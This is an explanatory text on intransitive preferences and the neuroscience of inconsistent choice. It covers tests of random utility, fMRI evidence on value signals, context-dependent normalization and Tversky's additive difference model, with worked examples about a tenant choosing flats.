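The triangle inequality is a test of random utility that works for any noise distribution. Its proof starts from a single ranking of A, B and C. At most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true of that ranking, because all three together would put A above itself.

Now suppose that a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, always from the same distribution, and follows it. If ranking r has probability p(r) and makes n(r) of the three statements true, then

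P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = Σ p(r) × n(r) ≤ 2 × Σ p(r) = 2.

The equality holds because each choice probability is the total probability of the rankings that produce that choice, so a ranking that makes two statements true counts twice in the sum. The inequality holds because n(r) is at most 2. The same reasoning applied to the reverse cycle shows that the sum is at least 1.

Random utility satisfies this rule because any set of values ranks the options, ignoring ties, so a distribution of values gives a distribution of rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with proving that models based on random values and models based on random rankings predict exactly the same choice probabilities for pairs. The sum will not exceed 2 even if the errors are skewed, uneven or correlated with one another. The dice also satisfy the rule, with a sum of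 15/9.

The triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity can disagree in both directions:

| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal values of 7, 4 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.57 | No |
| Three dice | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.67 | Yes |
| The tenant's scoring table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| One ranking, with mistakes that depend on the pair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | No |

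The last row describes someone who always ranks A above B above C but sometimes chooses the lower-ranked option. This happens in 10 per cent of choices between A and B and between B and C, but in 40 per cent of choices between A and C, perhaps because those two are harder to compare. The sum exceeds 2 even though the ranking never changes. A violation therefore shows that no fixed distribution of rankings, and so no random utility model, can produce the choices, but it doesn't show that the person lacks a ranking.

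A sum below 2 also does not prove that the brain uses random utility. If the tenant followed her scoring table but clicked on the wrong flat 35 per cent of the time, each of the three probabilities would be 0.65 and the sum would be 1.95, even though her underlying procedure was still cyclic. Someone who alternated among several rankings would also pass, by the same argument that proves the rule. None of Yu and colleagues' patients significantly violated the triangle inequality, which is what a noisy value predicts, but this result did not exclude every other process.

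Researchers need more inequalities when there are more options. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) describes the choice probabilities that rankings can produce as a many-sided solid, with a corner for each ranking and an inequality for each flat side. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. Mathematicians doubt that anyone will find a manageable list of inequalities for every number of options, because a related problem belongs to a class with no known efficient solution. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) presents a statistical test that uses the corners of such a solid instead of its sides.

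### Measuring the inconsistency of one choice

These tests use only choices. Kurtz-David and colleagues wanted to see whether the value signal itself fluctuates when people choose inconsistently. Earlier brain studies, including one of intransitive choices between gambles, had given each subject a single inconsistency score. Such a score can show which people are less consistent, but not what happens in the brain during a particular inconsistent choice.

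The researchers recruited 38 people but excluded five, mostly for moving their heads. In each of the 108 trials, a subject saw the budget as a line on a graph and had up to 12 seconds to select a point on it with a trackball. Each point was a lottery. For example, the point (11, 72) gave a 50 per cent chance of 11 tokens and a 50 per cent chance of 72. A token was worth 5 shekels, about $1.50, and subjects were paid for one trial chosen at random.

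The researchers then fitted a utility function to each subject's choices. If the function implies that a subject could have obtained an equally good lottery with 95 per cent of her budget, that trial has a discrepancy of 5 per cent. They squared and averaged these discrepancies across trials, and chose the function that minimized the result. That minimum is the subject's Money Metric Index, which is zero for someone whose choices fit the function perfectly. The median was 0.037 for the subjects and 0.219 for simulated subjects who chose at random.

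To score a single trial, the researchers removed it, refitted the function to the other 107 and recalculated the index. The trial's score was the drop in the index, so a larger drop meant the choice was more inconsistent with the others. The fitted function also gave a value for the lottery the subject chose on each trial. This value explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the inconsistency scores, so the researchers could look separately for brain activity related to each.

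### Inconsistency in the value regions

The BOLD signal in the medial prefrontal cortex and the adjoining anterior cingulate cortex was stronger on trials with higher inconsistency scores and on trials where the chosen lottery had a higher value. The two effects overlapped in 28.7 per cent of the area that tracked value in this part of the brain. Among regions selected from earlier studies, the researchers found both effects in the vmPFC, the anterior cingulate and the posterior cingulate. Inconsistency had no significant effect in the ventral striatum or in the primary visual cortex, which served as a control.

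In 24 of the 33 subjects, some part of these three regions tracked both value and inconsistency. The researchers used a lenient threshold for individual subjects (p < 0.15, or p < 0.2 for three of them), so the evidence for overlap comes mainly from the group results, which met much stricter thresholds.

The random utility model predicts that a value region will be more active, relative to the chosen option's usual value, when a person makes a bad choice. The worse option is chosen only when its own draw is unusually high or the other's is unusually low. With average values of 4 and 2 and the log-normal noise described above, the better option's draw averages 4.7 when it is chosen, which is 0.7 above its usual value. The worse option's draw averages 3.5 when it is chosen, or 1.5 above its usual value. If the better option's average value is 7 instead of 4, the worse option's draw averages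 4.3 when it is chosen, or 2.3 above its usual value. The more severe the inconsistency, the more the signal exceeds the chosen option's usual value. The brain analysis included the fitted value of the chosen lottery as a separate predictor, so the model predicts a link between inconsistency and activity.

Kurtz-David and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the winning draw is higher on average when the worse option wins. Whether this is true depends on how noise enters the value. It is false for the draws just described, where the winning draw averages 3.5 when the worse option wins and 4.7 when the better one does. It can be true if the brain adds an error from the same long-tailed distribution to every value. For example, if the errors are log-normal with a median of 1 and the same spread of 0.7, then shifted to average zero, the winning draw averages about 4.7 when the worse option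 wins and 4.0 when the better one does.

The researchers also simulated each subject's choices a thousand times under two skewed noise distributions. In every simulated subject, the error of the chosen lottery correlated with the inconsistency of the choice, with coefficients between about 0.05 and 0.17. These correlations are in the same direction as the brain result, but they involve only the error, not the total signal, so they support the weaker prediction.

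### The results that depended on the index

Only the index based on a fitted utility function was related to brain activity. The researchers applied the same procedure of removing one trial at a time to the number of GARP violations, which requires no such function, but the resulting scores were not related to activity in any part of the brain, even at a more lenient threshold. They also found no relationship with the Afriat index, which measures the single percentage by which all the budgets would have to shrink to remove the violations.

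Their explanation is that these measures vary too little. Removing a trial left the number of GARP violations unchanged in 73.4 per cent of cases, and a test has little power to detect an effect when the predictor is mostly zero. This is plausible, particularly since the scores based on violations did correlate with those from the fitted function. But the main finding still depends on an index that makes assumptions about how people value lotteries.

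The researchers also found no significant correlations between subjects' overall inconsistency and their average activity after correcting for multiple tests. Nearly all of the correlations in their supplementary table are negative, including one of −0.41 between the Afriat index and activity in the vmPFC, so more inconsistent people had, if anything, less activity there. This doesn't contradict the results for single trials, because someone's average activity can be low even if it rises when that person is inconsistent. But one can't use average activity in these regions to identify inconsistent people.

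The assumed utility function matters because the Money Metric Index is the sum of two parts. The first is the Varian index, which measures the smallest changes to the budgets that would make the choices satisfy GARP. The second, misspecification, measures how badly the best function of the assumed type describes the person. Someone who consistently followed a different type of utility function would have a Varian index of zero but still receive a positive score. Her most "inconsistent" trials would be those that the researchers' function predicted worst. Nobody knows how much each part contributes to the score, because computing the Varian index for 108 choices would have taken too long.

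As a check, the researchers replaced one standard formula for risk aversion with another, which should change the misspecification but not the real inconsistency. Activity in the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex still tracked the scores, so the result is less likely to come from one formula's particular errors. However, both formulas belong to the same model, in which people give extra weight to either the better or the worse outcome of a lottery. If a person's choices fit neither version, both could produce misleading scores.

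### Noise or another process

Changes of strategy could also look like noise. Eight of the 33 subjects seemed to change strategy between the four blocks of trials, for example from dividing the tokens in proportion to prices to taking the safe lottery whenever prices were similar. Someone who follows one consistent rule in the first half and another in the second would violate GARP without making a random error. The researchers therefore fitted a separate function to each block and found much the same brain result. This controls for slow changes, but not for switching between two rules from one trial to the next.

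Kurtz-David and colleagues accept that the variability in their model could come from fluctuations in attention or heuristics as well as from noise in neurons. This makes their model hard to distinguish from its rivals. If attention moves between the safe amount and the largest prize, an attribute-wise process could also produce inconsistent choices, and the vmPFC might be more active when the attributes conflict. They did not compare their model with an attribute-wise one. Their data show that activity in value regions varies with inconsistency, as expected if a single value is noisy, but don't show that the brain was computing a single value.

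The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Difficult choices, in which the lotteries along the line had similar values, were slightly more inconsistent, but difficulty explained only 1.4 per cent of the variation in the scores. The brain result remained when they controlled for difficulty and for a measure of confidence. They report that value regions became more closely connected with one another as value rose but not as inconsistency rose, and take this as a sign of a random process. This argument is weaker, since a null result in 33 people could also mean that there was an effect too small to detect.

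Recordings from single neurons provide more direct evidence that value signals fluctuate. Kurtz-David and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which variation in the firing of OFC neurons predicted choices between options that were almost equally attractive. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, suggests why the brain would tolerate such variation. A more precise value signal would make choices more consistent but use more energy, and past a certain point the gain in consistency may not justify the extra energy.

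### Noise before and after the value

Even if each option has a single value, noise can enter before the value signal forms, while the brain is still processing the amounts on offer. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude* links changes in people's willingness to take risks to the precision of magnitude signals in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. When this signal was less precise, a model fitted to the choices also showed a noisier representation of the first option. Such a person could combine the amounts in the same way each time and still choose differently, because the amounts had seemed different.

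Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, study the same problem by asking people which of two sequences of numbers has the larger sum. They use the task to look for the source of imprecision when people compare options attribute by attribute. Noise can therefore be part of an attribute-by-attribute account as well as an option-wise one. The tenant might make random errors when comparing rents even if she never worked out either flat's overall value.

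Noise can also enter after the brain has computed a value, as the hand carries out the choice. Kurtz-David and colleagues tested for this by asking subjects to move the trackball to a marked point on a line. In a second task, subjects moved it to a pair of coordinates, which tested how precisely they handled the numbers. Across subjects, neither kind of imprecision correlated significantly with inconsistent choice (0.14 for movement and 0.11 for numbers), and no brain area tracked both imprecise movement and inconsistent choice.

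These controls were small. The brain analysis for the movement task included only 22 people, and with that many, an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. The choices also suggest some slips. On 9.5 per cent of trials, subjects put more tokens into the more expensive account. This is always a mistake when both accounts are equally likely to pay, since swapping the two amounts would give the same lottery for less. The more expensive account exceeded the other by more than 10 per cent on only 1.8 per cent of trials, so most of the mistakes were near an equal split, where a small error of the hand would be enough to cause them.

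Later work by some of the same researchers gives movement a larger role. Madar, Kurtz-David and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-acquired Functional Connectivity Predicts Choice Inconsistency*, write that earlier studies had linked inconsistent choices to activity in both value and motor networks. They asked whether resting brain activity could predict how inconsistent someone's later choices would be. According to the abstract in Tel Aviv University's *2024- Reprints*, forty people had a resting scan before making risky choices, and the researchers trained models on how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. Models limited to value and motor regions predicted inconsistency, as did whole-brain models, which relied mostly on connections between value and motor regions. A neural network pretrained on scans from 37,000 people also made significant predictions after further training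 on the new data.

This weakens the conclusion that inconsistency comes almost entirely from computing value, but it doesn't show that clumsy movements cause the inconsistency. The predictor was a connection between the two networks, measured while people were not choosing anything. Noise may enter as the brain turns a value into a movement, or people with weaker connections may also have noisier values.

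Tracking the hand during a choice may not easily separate these possibilities. *Disentangling decision uncertainty and motor noise curved movement trajectories* reports that natural variation in movement could explain most of the curved paths people's hands took as they chose. Researchers who read every curve as a sign of uncertainty would therefore overstate how uncertain people were. They could also mistake a change in the decision for poor motor control, because, as *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies* notes, people often start moving in one direction and then change their minds.

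Consistency may also depend on regions outside both networks. In *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making*, researchers applied a weak electric current over an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. People who received anodal stimulation, one form of the current, had the fewest GARP violations. This experiment provides some evidence of a cause because it changed brain activity directly, which a brain scan does not. The current might have made a value signal more precise, or it might equally have helped people apply the same rule for sharing tokens from one budget to the next.

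## When the value signal depends on the alternatives

The brain may respond differently to the same option on different occasions because of noise, or because the response depends on what else is available. In 1999, researchers at the University of Fribourg recorded from the OFC of two macaques that preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal. The monkeys followed this order in at least 90 per cent of their choices, but they made no choices during the recordings. Instead, each trial began with a picture that predicted one food, and each block of trials used only two of the three foods.

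Of the 65 neurons that distinguished between the foods, 40 responded differently to the same food when the other food in the block changed. One neuron fired while the monkey waited for apple in blocks with cereal, but not in blocks with raisins. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz report a similar shift in nearly half of the striatal neurons they studied.

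Relative coding, in which an option's value signal depends on the alternatives, seems to conflict with Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's finding of menu-invariant neurons in the OFC. Whether it could cause a preference cycle depends on how the alternatives affect the signal.

### Range adaptation

A neuron can fire only so fast, yet the same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and cars in the afternoon. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that the brain copes with this through range adaptation, in which a neuron spreads its firing rates over whatever range of values is currently on offer. In its simplest form,

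r = r_max × (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

Here r is the firing rate, r_max is the highest rate, V is the value of the offer, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest values in the current context. Suppose r_max is 20 spikes per second. If offers range in value from 0 to 4, an offer worth 2 produces 10 spikes per second. If they range from 0 to 10, the same offer produces only 4 spikes per second.

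Padoa-Schioppa reported this kind of adaptation in OFC neurons in 2009, in both offer value cells and chosen value cells, including cells that fired less as value rose. Kobayashi and colleagues found it too. The neurons they recorded adapted partly from one trial to the next but seemed to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully. This delay helps explain how a neuron could show both range adaptation and menu invariance. If the alternative to apple juice changes on every trial, the neuron cannot adjust fully to any one pair, so its response to apple juice can stay much the same.

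In the Fribourg experiment, each pair of foods lasted for a whole block. Suppose raisins, apple and cereal had values of 9, 6 and 3. A fully adapted neuron would fire 0 spikes per second for apple in a block with raisins, where apple is at the bottom of the range, and 20 in a block with cereal, where it is at the top. The rate would fall to 0 only if the neuron adapted to the lowest value as well as the highest. If its scale always began at zero, apple would still produce about 13 spikes per second in the block with raisins.

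Range adaptation creates a difficulty when two groups of neurons adapt separately. Suppose offers of apple juice range in value from 0 to 10 and offers of grape juice from 0 to 2. After adaptation, apple juice worth 5 produces 10 spikes per second in the apple juice cells, while grape juice worth 2 produces 20 in the grape juice cells. A brain that only compared firing rates would choose the grape juice, even though it is worth less. WashU Medicine's account of a 2017 study by Padoa-Schioppa and three colleagues describes a circuit that receives both signals and corrects for the difference in scale. A complete correction would keep the rescaling from affecting the monkey's choices, but a partial one would leave them dependent on the offers it had recently seen.

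*BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports evidence of the same process in people choosing between a fixed payment now and a larger one later. The value of the later payment varied over a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. The results were consistent with a steeper response to value in the narrow condition, throughout a network that included the vmPFC and ventral striatum.

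Recent offers can also affect people's choices. Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference*, asked 21 people to choose repeatedly between a sure sum and an even chance of double or nothing. The sure sum was between £1 and £5 in some blocks and between £2 and £6 in others. The model that best fitted the choices subtracted a constant from every amount in the richer blocks, so that £4 counted for less there. This would not affect someone who cared only about the average payoff, because the same subtraction applies to both options. But many people's willingness to gamble varied with the stakes. Someone who gambled more at higher stakes would be more likely to gamble when the sure sum was £4 in the poorer blocks, because £4 seemed like more there.

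The evidence for this effect was modest (p = 0.042), and people gambled about equally often in both kinds of block. A model that adjusted for context by division fitted less well than one that used subtraction. This isn't evidence against range adaptation, because both ranges were £4 wide, so the range adaptation formula divides by the same number in every block and only the amount it subtracts changes.

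### Divisive normalization

In divisive normalization, the brain divides the value of each option by a term that includes the values of the others:

r_i = r_max × V_i / (σ + V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n)

The constant σ is positive and limits the response when all the values are small. Suppose r_max is 50 spikes per second, σ is 2, and two options have values of 10 and 8. The divisor is 20, so the responses are 25 and 20. A third option worth 6 raises the divisor to 26, which lowers the first two responses to 19.2 and 15.4. The difference between them falls from 5 spikes per second to 3.8.

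This matters if noise enters after the division. If each response then varies with a standard deviation of 5, the worse of the two original options produces the stronger signal 24 per cent of the time with two options and 29 per cent of the time with three. A third option could therefore make people less accurate in choosing between the other two, even if they never choose it.

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported such an effect in monkeys and people in 2013. The more valuable the worst of three options was, the less reliably their subjects picked the better of the other two. In 2020 Gluth and colleagues repeated the human experiment and did not find the effect, but people did look more at the third option when it was more valuable, which suggests that attention may play a part in choices among three options. Members of the original team disputed the conclusion of Gluth and colleagues in a published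 reply. At the least, the failed replication makes the original human result weak evidence that the brain divides values in this way.

Recordings give some support to division. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that value signals in this part of the frontal lobe undergo divisive normalization, and that the effect depends on the kind of choice the subject faces. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* extends the formula so that the divisor includes past options as well as present ones. The part of its model that handles present options matches recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a parietal region that helps direct eye movements, but it is not settled where in the brain past options are handled.

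*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* casts doubt on divisive normalization, which gave a poor account of how people in its experiments learned the values of options from rewards. It also notes that there is little neural evidence of division in the brain's main value regions, although division may occur in areas that handle perception and attention. There is stronger evidence that value regions adapt to the range of recent offers.

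Even if the brain does divide values, dividing all the options' values by the same positive number cannot change their order. The tenant's flats A, B and C have values of 220, 210 and 200, so, ignoring σ, the divisor is 430 for A and B, 410 for B and C, and 420 for A and C. The divisor changes from pair to pair, but it is the same for both flats in a pair, so A still beats B, B beats C and A beats C. As with fixed values, symmetrical noise could then produce accidental cycles but not a majority cycle.

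The same reasoning applies to range adaptation when both options share a scale. It also means a shared divisor cannot explain why a decoy reverses a preference. When the agent mentioned flat D, the tenant switched from C to A. D would increase the divisor for both A and C, which could make her choice between them less reliable but could not raise A's signal above C's.

### Value differences

The brain could also subtract one value from another. A neuron that did this when two offers appeared in turn would follow the formula

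r = r_0 + k × (V_current − V_previous)

where r_0 is the neuron's baseline rate and k determines how strongly it responds. Let r_0 be 10 spikes per second and k be 2. A second offer worth 5 produces 14 spikes per second if the first offer was worth 3, but only 8 if the first was worth 6.

Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015), in *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, describe signals of this kind. They recorded 124 neurons in the ventral striatum of monkeys and compared them with 156 vmPFC neurons their laboratory had studied earlier in the same task. In each trial, two gambles for water appeared one second apart, each shown as a bar whose colours indicated the size of the prize and the chance of winning it. The monkeys chose the gamble with the higher average payoff about 83 per cent of the time.

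When the first gamble appeared, some neurons in both regions fired more as its value rose, and others fired less. After the second gamble appeared, neurons that fired more for higher values of one gamble tended to fire less for higher values of the other, as the formula predicts. Strait and colleagues suggest that cells representing the two offers inhibit each other until one side wins.

The opposition was weak. Across neurons, the correlation between the effects of the two values was −0.22 in the vmPFC and −0.29 in the ventral striatum, so one effect accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the other. Few neurons tracked either value. *Choice-relevant information transformation along a ventrodorsal axis in the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that 16 per cent of vmPFC neurons responded to the value of the first offer when it appeared. When the second offer appeared, 14 per cent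 responded to its value and fewer than 10 per cent still responded to the value of the first. The subtraction therefore describes a tendency in the population rather than the behaviour of a typical vmPFC neuron.

A neuron that subtracts context-free values cannot cause a cycle either. The differences between the tenant's three flats, taken in order around the loop, are 10, 10 and −20. They add up to zero, so they cannot all have the same sign, as they would in a cycle. The leads in her scoring table added up to 3, which no set of fixed values could produce.

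### Rescaled values or finished comparisons

Hayden and Niv regard relative signals as the result of a comparison. They argue that if a neuron's response to apple depends on whether apple is better than the alternative, the brain has already compared the two, so the neuron cannot be supplying the values used in the comparison. No one could work out from such a signal what apple is worth on its own. The signal would show only that apple ranks above one food and below another, which the monkey's choices already show.

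Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the Fribourg neurons are better explained as carrying a value on an adjustable scale. With only two foods in a block, this explanation predicts the same responses as a preference signal, because the preferred food is also at the top of the range. The predictions differ when the amounts vary. A neuron that signalled only which juice the monkey preferred would respond equally to three and six drops of apple juice, provided that the monkey preferred both to the alternative, while a neuron that signalled a rescaled value would respond more to six. OFC neurons respond in this graded way, and their responses vary linearly with value. Offer value cells also used the same range of firing rates whether or not their juice was the preferred one, which would not be expected if they signalled preference.

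This is good evidence against a simple ranking signal in the OFC, but a graded response does not rule out a difference signal, since differences are graded too. Menu invariance is the stronger argument against a difference signal in offer value cells, because a difference would change with the alternative. Both sides of the dispute cite much of the same evidence. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* lists the 1999 recordings among the findings that support the theory that the OFC represents value, while Hayden and Niv use them to question it.

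Experiments that present offers in sequence should help, because a signal that appears before the second offer cannot result from comparing the two. In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, 46 of 122 vmPFC neurons fired in relation to an offer's value, and the main results held for the first offer alone. Hayden and Niv accept that activity tracks the value of the first offer but doubt that it is a pure value signal. *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (Azab and Hayden, 2017) found that responses to the first offer partly reflected whether the monkey would choose it. A monkey that sees a large prize at good odds can begin to settle on it before the alternative appears, by comparing it with what it expects to see next.

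Both sides could be right about different neurons. Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Economic Decisions through Circuit Inhibition*, found that similar groups of OFC neurons take part in a choice whether the offers appear together or one after the other. They propose that the value of each offer indirectly inhibits the cells that encode the opposite choice. On this account, some cells encode the values and others encode the developing decision, so a difference signal in one group would not show that other cells don't encode the value of each offer.

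Brain scans of people have not settled where the comparison happens. Rigoli and colleagues found that vmPFC activity followed the value of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, but *Transformation of stimulus value signals into motor commands during simple choice* places the values in the vmPFC and the comparison in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. Strait and colleagues detected difference signals about a tenth of a second after the second offer appeared, so a measure as slow as the BOLD signal could easily fail to separate a value signal from the comparison that follows it.

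Relative values can also persist when the original alternatives are no longer on offer. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which Palminteri and colleagues taught people which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. The researchers then offered the less rewarding option against the less punishing one. People tended to choose the less punishing option, although the other sometimes brought a reward and never a loss. Suppose the average results were 0.75 and 0.25 for the rewarding pair and −0.25 and −0.75 for the punishing pair. The less rewarding option then scores −0.25 relative to the average of its own pair, and the less punishing one scores +0.25.

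Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that people learn what to do rather than what each option is worth. But a brain that stored each option's value relative to its original context would make the same mistake. It would rank the options wrongly, though the ranking would still be consistent, with no cycles, as long as the stored values stayed fixed.

### Rescaling each attribute separately

The alternatives on offer can change how the options rank if the brain rescales each attribute separately before combining them. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* proposes that context effects arise because neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it to the options on offer. The tenant's response to the decoy shows how this could work. Suppose she gives 45 points to the largest flat on offer and none to the smallest, 55 points to the cheapest and none to the most expensive,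 and points in proportion for anything in between. When only A and C are on offer, A gets 45 points for size and C gets 55 for rent, so she takes C.

Adding flat D, which has 58 square metres and rents for €1,150, widens the range of rents from €200 to €250 but leaves the range of sizes unchanged. A, previously the most expensive flat, is now €50 cheaper than D. That is a fifth of the new range, so A gets 11 points for rent. A now has 56 points in total, C has 55 and D has 36, so the tenant switches to A.

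Peter Landry and Ryan Webb's theory of pairwise normalization (2021) applies division to attributes in a similar way. In its simplest form, an option's score against one alternative is

S(x against y) = x_1/(x_1 + y_1) + x_2/(x_2 + y_2) + … + x_n/(x_n + y_n)

where x_1 is what the first attribute of option x is worth, y_1 is what the same attribute of option y is worth, and so on. In a choice between two options, the higher score wins.

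Suppose the agent has three more flats, all at the same rent, and the tenant puts a monthly value on the size, light and quiet of each:

| Flat | Size | Light | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | €10 | €30 | €90 | €130 |
| F | €90 | €10 | €30 | €130 |
| G | €30 | €90 | €10 | €130 |

If she added up the values, she would be indifferent between the flats. Under pairwise normalization, E's score against F is 10/100 for size, 30/40 for light and 90/120 for quiet:

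| Pair | Size | Light | Quiet | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E beats F | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| F beats G | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| G beats E | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

The scores form a cycle because each attribute has its own divisor. When she compares E with F, the divisor is 100 for size and 40 for light, so a euro's worth of light counts 2.5 times as much as a euro's worth of size. When she compares F with G, the divisors are 120 and 100, so it counts only 1.2 times as much. The relative weight of the attributes therefore changes from pair to pair, even though their value to her in euros stays the same.

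The cycle does not depend on the flats being equally good. If the light in G were worth €100 instead of €90, G would be worth €140 in total, but F would still beat it by 1.59 to 1.41.

The cycle also persists when the scores are noisy. If each score varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the tenant chooses E over F, F over G and G over E about 76 per cent of the time each. This is a majority cycle, and the three probabilities add up to 2.28, which violates the triangle inequality. Doubling the standard deviation lowers each probability to about 64 per cent. The majority cycle remains, but the probabilities then add up to 1.91, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

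One evaluator is enough for all of this. The rankings of the flats by size, light and quiet follow the same pattern as the three flatmates' rankings in Condorcet's paradox, but here the attributes are only inputs to one formula, which works the same way for every pair.

With two attributes, the same formula cannot produce a cycle. The two options' scores always add up to 2, so x wins if its score is more than 1, which simplifies to x_1 × x_2 > y_1 × y_2. The option with the larger product of attributes therefore wins, and an option's product is the same whatever it is compared with. The tenant would choose as if she had given each flat a context-free value, although she had only compared attributes within pairs. Her original cycle involved just size and rent, so it needs a different kind of nonlinearity, such as the one in Tversky's model of attribute differences.

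## How attribute-by-attribute comparison works and when it produces cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave attribute-wise comparison its best-known mathematical form. In his additive difference model, a person prefers option x to option y when

φ_1(u_1(x) − u_1(y)) + φ_2(u_2(x) − u_2(y)) + … + φ_n(u_n(x) − u_n(y)) > 0

Here u_1(x) is what the first attribute of x is worth to the person, and φ_1 is a difference function, which converts an advantage on that attribute into points. Each difference function is continuous and rises as the advantage grows. It also satisfies φ(−d) = −φ(d), so an advantage for x adds as many points as the same advantage for y would take away. The tenant's scoring table is a rougher version of this model, because it gives no points for a rent gap of €100.

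### Fixed weights produce no cycles

The simplest difference function multiplies every advantage by a fixed positive weight, so that φ_i(d) = t_i × d. The sum then splits into two parts:

[t_1 × u_1(x) + … + t_n × u_n(x)] − [t_1 × u_1(y) + … + t_n × u_n(y)]

The first bracket contains only the attributes of x, and the second only those of y. Each bracket is therefore a context-free value, and the person chooses the option with the higher one. At €22 per square metre, flat A's extra space is worth €110, but its rent is €100 higher than B's, so A leads by €10. This equals the difference between their summed values, €220 and €210. A tenant who compares attributes with fixed weights makes the same choices as one who values each flat separately, and neither will choose in a cycle without making an error.

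Adding noise to the model does not help distinguish the two tenants. Tversky extended the model by letting the probability of choosing x rise with the total number of points. With fixed weights, this probability depends only on the difference between the two summed values, so both tenants would also make mistakes equally often. Telling them apart requires evidence about how they reach their choices, such as where they look or their neural activity.

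### Which difference functions preserve transitivity

Tversky proved that the answer depends on the number of attributes that vary between the options:

- With one attribute, choices are always transitive.
- With two attributes, choices are transitive if and only if the difference functions have the same shape, apart from a change of units. In symbols, φ_1(d) = φ_2(t × d) for some positive t.
- With three or more attributes, choices are transitive if and only if every difference function is a straight line.

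With two attributes, if x is better by a on one and y is better by b on the other, and the same function φ applies to both differences, x is chosen when φ(a) > φ(b). Because φ is increasing, this happens exactly when a > b. The shape of φ affects the margin but not which option is chosen, so the choices are the same as they would be with fixed weights.

A third attribute changes this because two smaller advantages can now be weighed against one larger one, and the curve determines which side counts for more. For example, the tenant's flats E, F and G were each worth €130 in total. E is better than F by €20 on light and €60 on quiet, and F is better than E by €80 on size. The other two pairs have the same three gaps on different attributes.

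| Difference function | Points for gaps of €20 and €60 | Points for a gap of €80 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80 | 80 | Three ties |
| Square root | 12.2 | 8.9 | E beats F, F beats G, G beats E |
| Square | 4,000 | 6,400 | F beats E, G beats F, E beats G |

Both curves produce cycles, but in opposite directions. The square root favours the flat with two modest advantages, and the square favours the flat with one large advantage.

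Tversky's proof that the functions must be linear starts with ties. By the two-attribute result, the units can be chosen so that all three attributes share one function φ. Suppose x ties with y because advantages of a and b balance a disadvantage of c, so that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). Suppose y ties with z in the same way, with gaps of a′, b′ and c′. If preferences are transitive, x must also tie with z, so φ(a + a′) + φ(b + b′) = φ(c + c′). The balancing disadvantage therefore adds up across pairs, which for a continuous function implies that c = pa + qb for some constants p and q. When b is zero, c must equal a, so p is 1, and q is 1 by the same reasoning. Therefore c = a + b, so φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b), and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero.

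The theorem also explains why Landry and Webb's pairwise normalization produced a cycle with three attributes but could not produce one with two. The fraction x_1/(x_1 + y_1) depends only on the ratio of x_1 to y_1, and therefore only on the difference between their logarithms. Pairwise normalization is thus an additive difference model in which u is a logarithm and every attribute has the same S-shaped difference function.

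If even one function is curved and there are three or more attributes, the theorem guarantees that a cycle exists somewhere among the options the person could face, but not that any particular three options will form one. Tversky warned that such cycles might be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. He listed seven earlier preference experiments that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, and suggested that the researchers had lacked a model for choosing which options to use.

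His result also bears on the pattern that Rieskamp and colleagues reported, in which people often violate strong stochastic transitivity but rarely the weak form. If a noisy additive difference model with three or more attributes never violates the weak form, its functions must be straight lines, and it then satisfies the strong form too. A noisy additive difference model can therefore produce the pattern only if the options vary on two attributes, or if the researchers happened not to test the options that would form a majority cycle.

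### Thresholds

An extreme kind of curve gives no weight to small differences. The brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* included these three gambles: A offers a 29 per cent chance of $500, B a 32 per cent chance of $475, and C a 35 per cent chance of $450. A person choosing between two of them might take the larger prize when the probabilities differ by less than 5 points, and the more likely prize otherwise.

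| Pair | Gap in probability | Gap in prize | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 points | $25 | A, for the larger prize |
| B and C | 3 points | $25 | B, for the larger prize |
| A and C | 6 points | $50 | C, for the better odds |

The rule produces a cycle every time, even without noise. Someone who multiplied each prize by its probability would value A at $145, B at $152 and C at $157.50, and would always take the safer gamble.

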